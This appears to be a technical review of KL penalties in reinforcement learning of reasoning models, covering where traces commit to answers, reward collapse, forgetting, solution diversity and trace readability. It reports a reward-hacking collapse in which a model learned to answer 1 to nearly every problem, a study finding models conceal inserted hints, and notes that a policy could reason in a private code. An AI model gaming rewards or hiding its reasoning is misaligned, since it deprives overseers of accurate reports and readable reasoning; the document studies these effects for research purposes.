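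The answer usually settled at one sentence, called the *commitment boundary*. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through that model's traces, depending on the problem set, and often only 13 to 23 per cent through those from Google's Gemma 4. After the boundary, the traces often still contained expressions of doubt and repeated checks, but the answer stayed the same.

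If a policy diverges from the reference only in this later text, the divergence should add much less to the answer term than to the trace term. Scalena and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on each part of the trace by randomly changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 and forcing the model to answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer survives when the changes come before the boundary | Answer survives when the changes come after it |
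|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference between changes made before and after the boundary. When the later text was changed, the model could still use the intact reasoning before it. But when the earlier text was changed, the rest of the trace was missing, so no later text could have corrected the errors. The later text also matters, since changing half of its numbers altered 28 per cent of the answers.

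*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that inserting an incorrect value into a trace affected answers more than deleting the end of the trace, and that models often copied the incorrect value. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also found that text inserted into a trace changed the output. When asked to explain the change, models failed to mention the inserted text in more than 90 per cent of the cases with extreme hints.

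The position of a divergence in the trace is an imperfect predictor of its effect on the answer. For example, a policy can diverge late by skipping a final check, which may not change the answer, or by writing a wrong number, which likely will.

In these tests, a model may notice the edit and behave differently as a result. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected such edits with only very modest accuracy, so noticing the edit probably does not explain most of the changed answers. A more serious limitation is that random edits do not resemble the changes that training makes. Training can change a plan together with all the calculations that follow from it, whereas a random edit leaves a number that contradicts the text around it.

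### When the answer changes without the trace

In an extreme case from Ye and colleagues, training changed the answers far more than the reasoning. They rewarded outputs for agreeing with other outputs to the same question, using 7,500 MATH problems, eight outputs per question and a KL coefficient of 0.005. When the reward was a simple majority vote, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer 1 to almost everything. Over the last 50 steps, its average reward approached the maximum of 2, which includes a point for correct formatting, but its accuracy had fallen from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent, about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

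The reasoning could remain sound. In one output, the model correctly calculated that the sum of two values was −5/3, wrote that it would now give the answer, but then answered 1.

The total KL stayed low during this kind of collapse, even as accuracy approached zero. Ye and colleagues measured the two parts of the output separately and found that KL rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. Someone monitoring only the total could have missed a failure that was visible in the answer tokens.

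Blocking the reward's gradient on the answer tokens prevented the collapse. The full method combines this mask and the graded reward with extra votes, which the model casts after comparing pairs of its own solutions. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks.

| Starting model | Majority vote | Full method without the mask | Full method | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.64 | 34.20 | 35.19 | 35.55 |
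| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.92 | 30.68 | 31.21 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.42 | 42.15 | 43.25 | 43.90 |

The mask alone added between 0.5 and 1.1 points. These scores understate its benefit late in training, because Ye and colleagues report the best checkpoint of any baseline that collapsed. In a longer run with Qwen3-14B-Base, majority-vote accuracy on their validation problems peaked at 79.8 per cent and ended at 75.1. With the full method, it peaked at 80.6 and ended at 80.3.

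Training remained stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the reward's gradient, degraded gradually at a half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. Ye and colleagues found no sign that the model learned to argue for a popular answer in its trace under full masking, although masking did not rule this out. KL on the reasoning tokens stayed under control, and the reasoning did not become uniform across outputs.

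### Whether the penalty favours changing the answer

Ye and colleagues offer a lemma to explain why the collapse concentrated on the answer. A token-level KL penalty accumulates over many tokens when the reasoning changes, but over only a few when the answer changes. They conclude that the penalty favors changes to the answer over changes to the reasoning.

The argument is based on the number of terms and leaves out their size. If a trace has just derived −5/3, the reference might give 1 a probability of only $10^{-6}$. A policy that almost always writes 1 there diverges by about 13.8 nats on that one token. The same change produces a small divergence only if the trace leaves the answer open. If the reference would write 1 a fifth of the time, the divergence is 1.6 nats.

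The two routes to a fixed answer can be compared exactly. Suppose a policy keeps the reference's traces but always ends with answer $a$. Its divergence from the reference is the left side of

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x,z)\big]\ \ge\ -\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x).$$

The right side is the smallest possible divergence for a policy that always answers $a$, by the same calculation as for perfect accuracy. The inequality holds because the average of a negative logarithm is never less than the negative logarithm of the average. Changing only the answer therefore produces at least as much divergence as the smallest change to the whole output that guarantees $a$. The two divergences are equal only if the reference gives $a$ the same probability after every trace.

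For example, suppose 2 per cent of the reference's traces lead almost certainly to 1, and after all the others it writes 1 with a probability of $10^{-6}$. Changing only the answer gives a divergence of 13.5 nats, while writing only the traces that lead to 1 gives 3.9. In this case the penalty is smaller for arguing for the popular answer than for attaching it to unrelated reasoning, which is the opposite of what the lemma implies.

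The 3.9 nats in the example depend only on how often the reference reaches 1, not on the length of the trace. This also undermines a companion lemma, which holds that the KL needed to force agreement through the reasoning grows with the trace's length. The lemma is true if the policy must depart from the reference at a fixed share of positions.

The reward's gradient is a more likely cause of the collapse. Outputs that win a majority vote share an answer but reach it in different words, so updates to the answer tokens reinforce one another while updates to the reasoning tokens partly cancel. Because all prompts share the same weights, an answer that becomes common on some prompts also becomes more likely on others. Ye and colleagues prove in two other lemmas that a version of this feedback occurs even without the KL penalty.

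The penalty was also too weak to decide the outcome, since it pushed against a favoured token by at most 0.005, far less than a typical advantage. A majority-vote run with no KL penalty would test this, because the penalty could not be the cause if the collapse still concentrated on the answer tokens.

### Which measure to use

Total KL is the least reliable of these measures. It stayed low while majority voting ruined nearly every answer, and it can be large when rewording leaves the answer unchanged.

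Where the trace diverges is more informative. Divergence on the answer tokens revealed the collapse, and a small set of divergent positions accounted for the gains in the swapping experiments. But divergence at a given position can have a large effect or none, and the KL there does not indicate which.

Comparing answer counts from repeated samples of the policy and the reference is the best guide, because it directly measures whether training has changed the answers. To find out which part of the trace is responsible, a trainer can replace the policy's choice at one position with the reference's and let the policy finish the output many times. Token-level KL is useful for choosing which positions to test. Testing the ten most divergent positions with 100 continuations each takes 1,000 continuations, compared with 14,400 to test all the sentences of a typical trace in *Thought Anchors*.

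This ranking combines results from different models and tasks. None of these studies measured total KL, where it occurred in the trace, and resampled answers in the same training run, so we don't know how much better resampling would predict later changes.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would hold the answer-level KL fixed while varying the divergence in the trace. A trainer could take one reference model and a set of problems with short answers, and train several policies with separate penalties on the answer term and the trace term. The trainer could estimate the answer term by counting how often each answer appears, and subtract it from the episode-level KL to get the trace term. The trainer would tune the two penalty coefficients so that every policy ended with an answer-level KL of, say, 0.5 nats, while the trace term ranged from 5 to 200 nats.

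The policies would also need similar accuracy on the training problems. A policy can reach 0.5 nats by solving more problems or by drifting towards one popular answer, and these should not count as the same change.

The important test would compare the policies on new problems, where their answer-level KL may differ. If the policies with the most divergent traces also changed their answers most on those problems, trace divergence would predict answer changes that were not visible on the training problems. A trainer who cared only about answers would then have a reason to penalise divergence in the trace. If the answers changed equally under all the policies, the trainer would not have that reason.

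A version without reinforcement learning would take less compute. A researcher could sample outputs from the reference model, rewrite the traces without changing the answers, and fine-tune copies of the model on the results. One copy could be trained on lightly reworded traces and another on traces that use a different method. Because each answer would keep its original frequency, the answer-level KL on the training problems should stay near zero while the trace term varied.

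Sampling error limits what either version could detect. With ten common answers and 256 outputs from each model, two identical models would appear to differ by about 0.035 nats. Comparing two separate samples from the reference would show how much of any measured difference is noise.

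## What the penalty protects besides the answer

A trainer may want to limit divergence in the trace even when that divergence doesn't change the answers to the training problems. Training on mathematics can weaken a model's other abilities, narrow the range of ways it solves a problem, or make its reasoning hard to read. These losses can occur without lowering the reward or raising an answer-level KL on the training problems.

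### Abilities outside the training task

Fine-tuning a model on one task can damage abilities it learned earlier (*catastrophic forgetting*). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts this damage. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some with GRPO and no KL penalty, and others by imitating written solutions. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO copies kept much more of their earlier ability in unrelated subjects such as common sense and programming.

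KL(reference ‖ policy), measured on the new task's prompts, predicted how much a model forgot. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The measure is convenient because nobody can test every ability a model had before training. But the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, so they show that divergence accompanies forgetting but don't show that a penalty prevents it.

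Shenfeld and colleagues examined the relationship more closely in a small network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. The network outputs a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct. The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that skill it lost while training on parity alone. The same measure accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. KL(policy ‖ reference), the direction that a KL penalty normally uses, accounted for 93 per cent. Three measures of the change in the weights accounted for 34 to 58 per cent.

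The parity task is relevant to traces because part of its output is ungraded. The reward depends only on parity, but the network can choose among five digits of that parity, and its first training taught it to use all five equally. One set of fine-tuning labels used only 0 for even and 1 for odd, a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.6 nats, from an equal split. Another set used two digits for each parity, a divergence of 0.9 nats. If the network already classifies parity perfectly, all of this divergence lies in the ungraded choice. Yet forgetting followed the same curve against KL for both sets. A third set, designed to get every parity right while staying as close as possible to the starting model, caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

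This is good evidence that divergence can do harm without changing a graded result. But it comes from a network that outputs a single digit, so it does not show that rewording a 16,000-token trace has the same effect.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a less regular relationship. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve Countdown puzzles, then measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks. The correlation between this drop and KL(reference ‖ policy) was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27 per cent of the variation. The table gives their results for two small models, with drops in percentage points. In self-imitation, a model trains on correct outputs it wrote before training began. In imitation, it trains on correct outputs from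 a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Method | IFEval: KL | IFEval: drop | MMLU: KL | MMLU: drop | Countdown: KL | Countdown: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Self-imitation | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Imitation | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Self-imitation | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
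| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Imitation | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO always had the smallest KL and the smallest drop, but otherwise KL predicted the size of the drop poorly. Llama lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown, with a KL of 70.6, while Qwen lost 14 points after self-imitation on MMLU, with a KL of only 3.0. Output length may explain part of this, because the KL figures look like totals over whole outputs, and a puzzle solution that tries many combinations is probably longer than a reply to a multiple-choice question. Dividing KL by length might make the relationship more regular.

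Chen and colleagues also found that GRPO had similar gains and similar forgetting with the KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. They attribute the lack of forgetting to fresh samples from the current policy. Shenfeld and colleagues agree, having found that a method that only imitated the policy's own fresh correct outputs behaved much like GRPO.

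These runs caused little forgetting for the penalty to prevent, but longer runs may cause more. When Chen and colleagues simulated training with simple bell-shaped distributions, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the target was far from the starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study training on samples from earlier versions of the policy, which is common in large reasoning runs.

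*APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did find a benefit from the penalty when training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which accepts images and text, on visual reasoning problems. Without the penalty, the model improved faster on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, but later declined. With the penalty, it improved more slowly but kept improving, and it did better on general image-understanding benchmarks. In the results table, the unpenalised run still scores higher on MathVista, 64.1 to 60.5, but those scores appear to be each run's peak, which would hide the later decline.

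Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting, but unstable training might also explain it, since accuracy fluctuated more without the penalty. They weaken the penalty on correct outputs for hard problems. With eight outputs per problem, a correct output keeps 74 per cent of the usual penalty if four of the eight are wrong, and 29 per cent if seven are. This raised the MathVista score to 66.1, so the harm from the uniform penalty may come largely from applying it to problems that the reference model rarely solves.

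None of the three studies separates divergence in the trace from divergence in the answer, or shows what happens with very long traces. Shenfeld and colleagues do not report output lengths, and Chen and colleagues limited the training examples for imitation to 4,096 tokens. The experiment proposed in the previous section would help if researchers also tested its policies on unrelated tasks.

### The range of solutions

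When a problem has one correct answer, correct outputs can differ only in their traces. A policy that always uses algebra and a policy that sometimes uses geometry can have identical answer distributions, so an answer-level anchor penalizes them equally. Losing variety in the traces can matter because a model with several approaches is more likely to succeed at least once in $k$ attempts (pass@k).

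*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argued that maximising reward alone can collapse a model's outputs onto the single best one, even if the reward is perfect. With a verifiable reward, many correct outputs tie for best, so the objective does not require collapse. Whether the outputs collapse then depends on how training updates the policy, and two theorems about this reach opposite conclusions.

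Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting model. If the model can represent any distribution, that policy keeps the original proportions among correct outputs. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that GRPO without a KL penalty eventually gives one option a probability of 1, even when several options are correct. The first theorem assumes each update completely refits the policy to its own correct outputs, while the second assumes small steps in which more likely options gain probability faster.

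A small example shows how quickly the proportions between correct answers can change. Suppose a model has a separate score for each of three options and uses a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Two options are correct, with probabilities of 3 and 1 per cent, and the third is wrong. The average policy-gradient update raises each correct option's score in proportion to its current probability, so the first option's score initially rises three times as fast as the second's. By the time accuracy reaches 99 per cent, the ratio between their probabilities has grown from 3 to about 90. Sampling noise would add to this effect. A real network shares weights between outputs, so its proportions would change differently.

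*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing an outcome's reward by its probability under the policy. In the example, the two correct options would then be reinforced almost equally. The KL penalty would no longer have to prevent collapse and could be used only to keep the policy near the reference. But if an outcome means a final answer, the correction preserves variety among answers without protecting variety among the reasoning traces that lead to each answer.

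Some theory supports using the KL penalty to preserve variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. This trade-off is worthwhile if the base model is already capable, but the penalty can hold back a weak one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and argues that the penalty rules out collapse because the optimal policy gives a positive probability to everything the reference might write. But that probability can be tiny when β is small. Suppose two correct outputs are equally likely under the reference, but one earns 0.01 less reward because of a length penalty. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward output $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other.

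A weak penalty may even favour collapse. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the ideal policy keeps all of the reference's correct outputs in proportion, but a neural network may be unable to represent that policy. Training then has to choose among the policies that the network can represent. If π and π′ are two of these, with accuracies $\mu$ and $\mu'$, the penalised objective prefers π′ when

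$$\mu'-\mu\;>\;\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Suppose π uses many methods, is right 95 per cent of the time and is 3 nats from the reference. The narrower π′ uses one dependable method, is right 99 per cent of the time and is 8 nats away. The objective is higher for π′ whenever β is below 0.008, a range that includes the values in most of the recipes for long reasoning. Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues with a broader claim as its title, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*.

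Reversing the direction of the divergence might help, since the usual direction barely penalises a policy for dropping some of the reference's outputs. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that pass@k fell whether training used no penalty or one in the usual direction. The trained models solved only about 85 per cent of the problems they could solve before training.

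Their alternative first finds the problems that the starting model almost always solves and stores one correct output for each. During training, it applies a penalty only to these problems, using the stored outputs to compute either KL(reference ‖ policy) or the symmetric JS divergence. With KL(reference ‖ policy), this amounts to imitating the starting model's solutions, because the reference's probabilities are constants that do not affect the gradient. The trainer therefore doesn't need to keep the reference in memory. On mathematics and database queries, the method beat GRPO on both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k.

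The direction of the divergence may not have produced this improvement, because the method also changes which problems have a penalty and which model's outputs the penalty uses. GRPO's usual $k_3$ loss already follows the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy) at each token, but on text that the policy wrote. If the policy now rarely starts a geometric solution, few of its samples contain one for the penalty to act on, whereas a stored output keeps the geometric solution in the training data. A run that applied the usual penalty only to the solved problems would help separate these explanations.

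*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) reverses a different divergence, the one between the policy and the distribution that training aims for. Sampling from that distribution is impractical, so the method approximates it within each group of outputs.

Variety does not always shrink during training. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues found that success within 1,024 attempts rose and then levelled off during early training, when the recipe included a weak penalty, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. They interpret this as the model first discovering new methods and then using them more reliably. Without the same curve for an unpenalised run, we cannot tell whether the penalty helped.

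### Readable traces

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example of a capable model with hard-to-read traces. It mixed languages even though its training penalised divergence at every token. But the penalty was weak, and the periodic resets meant that the reference could come to mix languages too. In the earlier example of a switch into Chinese, the first Chinese token incurs a penalty of only 0.006 at β = 0.001, even if the trainer sums the penalty. The original reference was also a base model with no special training in writing clear explanations, and an anchor can preserve readability only if the reference writes readable traces.

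A summed penalty on the trace is much better at preventing gibberish than at preventing a fluent switch into another language. Suppose a policy confidently writes 1,000 tokens that each have a probability of 0.001 under the reference. The divergence is 6,900 nats, and at β = 0.001 the penalty is 6.9, far more than the reward for a correct answer. A fluent switch avoids most of this penalty. The penalty favours text that is likely under the reference, which a particular reader may not be able to follow.

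An answer-level anchor does not protect readability, because it does not depend on how the trace is written. A policy could reason in a private code and incur no penalty if its answers kept their original frequencies. The answer-span KL is slightly stricter, but the policy could keep it low by ending the coded trace with "so x = 7".

Trainers can address readability directly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a language-consistency reward to the outcome reward and length penalty for its reasoning and agent tasks. If such a reward were worth 0.1 times the share of the trace in the prompt's language, a trace that was half in Chinese would lose 0.05, about eight times the KL cost of the switch. Unlike a KL penalty, this reward leaves the policy free to change its reasoning as long as it keeps to the prompt's language. It doesn't address other readability problems, such as missing steps or undefined symbols.

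*DeepSeek-V3.2* also restricts which tokens the policy can sample. It uses *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most likely tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches a limit such as 0.95. In an English trace, a Chinese token with a probability of 0.001 will usually fall outside this set. The policy then cannot sample it, so training cannot reward an output that contains it.

Restricting sampling to a subset of tokens creates a mismatch when the trainer computes probability ratios. If the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.95, a token with an original probability of 0.40 is sampled with a probability of about 0.42. If the weights have not changed, the ratio should be 1, but using the current policy's full distribution gives 0.95. DeepSeek's *Keep Sampling Mask* removes the mismatch by saving the set of allowed tokens and applying the same restriction to the current policy.

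*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that top-p sampling with this mask preserves language consistency, but gives no measurement of the effect. The recipe also included the consistency reward, so the mask's contribution is hard to judge. The mask's cutoff depends on the policy's current probabilities, so a foreign word can enter the allowed set if other updates make it likely enough. The mask also blocks unusual English tokens that might begin a useful new approach, the kind of token that Ring-Zero's update rule is designed to promote.

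Tang and colleagues evaluated readability more broadly by comparing their one-trillion-parameter model's traces with those of GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B on 90 AIME problems. For each pair of traces, a language model chose the one with the clearer explanation, stronger logic and fewer flaws. Their model won most comparisons against each of the other four.

They conclude that people would find these traces easier to follow, but no people took part in the comparison. The judge may have favoured features that do not always help a reader, such as the numbered headings the model often uses, or the brevity of its traces, which were less than half as long as its rivals' on problems that all five models solved. Some traces contain phrases such as "brain fart" and "wing it", which appears just before the model guesses an answer.

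Tang and colleagues also tested the traces by training weaker models on them, on the theory that clear reasoning is easier to learn from. Qwen2.5-32B scored 78.4 after training on 100,000 of their examples and 72.6 after training on 800,000 from DeepSeek-R1. This test doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but the higher score could reflect more accurate solutions instead of clearer ones.

Ring-Zero's last two training stages had no KL penalty, so a model can apparently produce well-organised traces without one that late in training. But the earlier stages may have helped, and editing traces for self-distillation may have improved readability more than any KL penalty did. The rival models also differ in too many ways for a comparison with them to isolate the penalty's effect.

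None of these studies varies β and measures how readable the resulting traces are. A useful experiment would train the same model at several values of β, with a fixed reference model that writes readable traces, and ask people to find errors in traces of similar length and accuracy. It should also include a run with a language-consistency reward and no KL penalty, to test whether the penalty improves readability beyond keeping the trace in one language.
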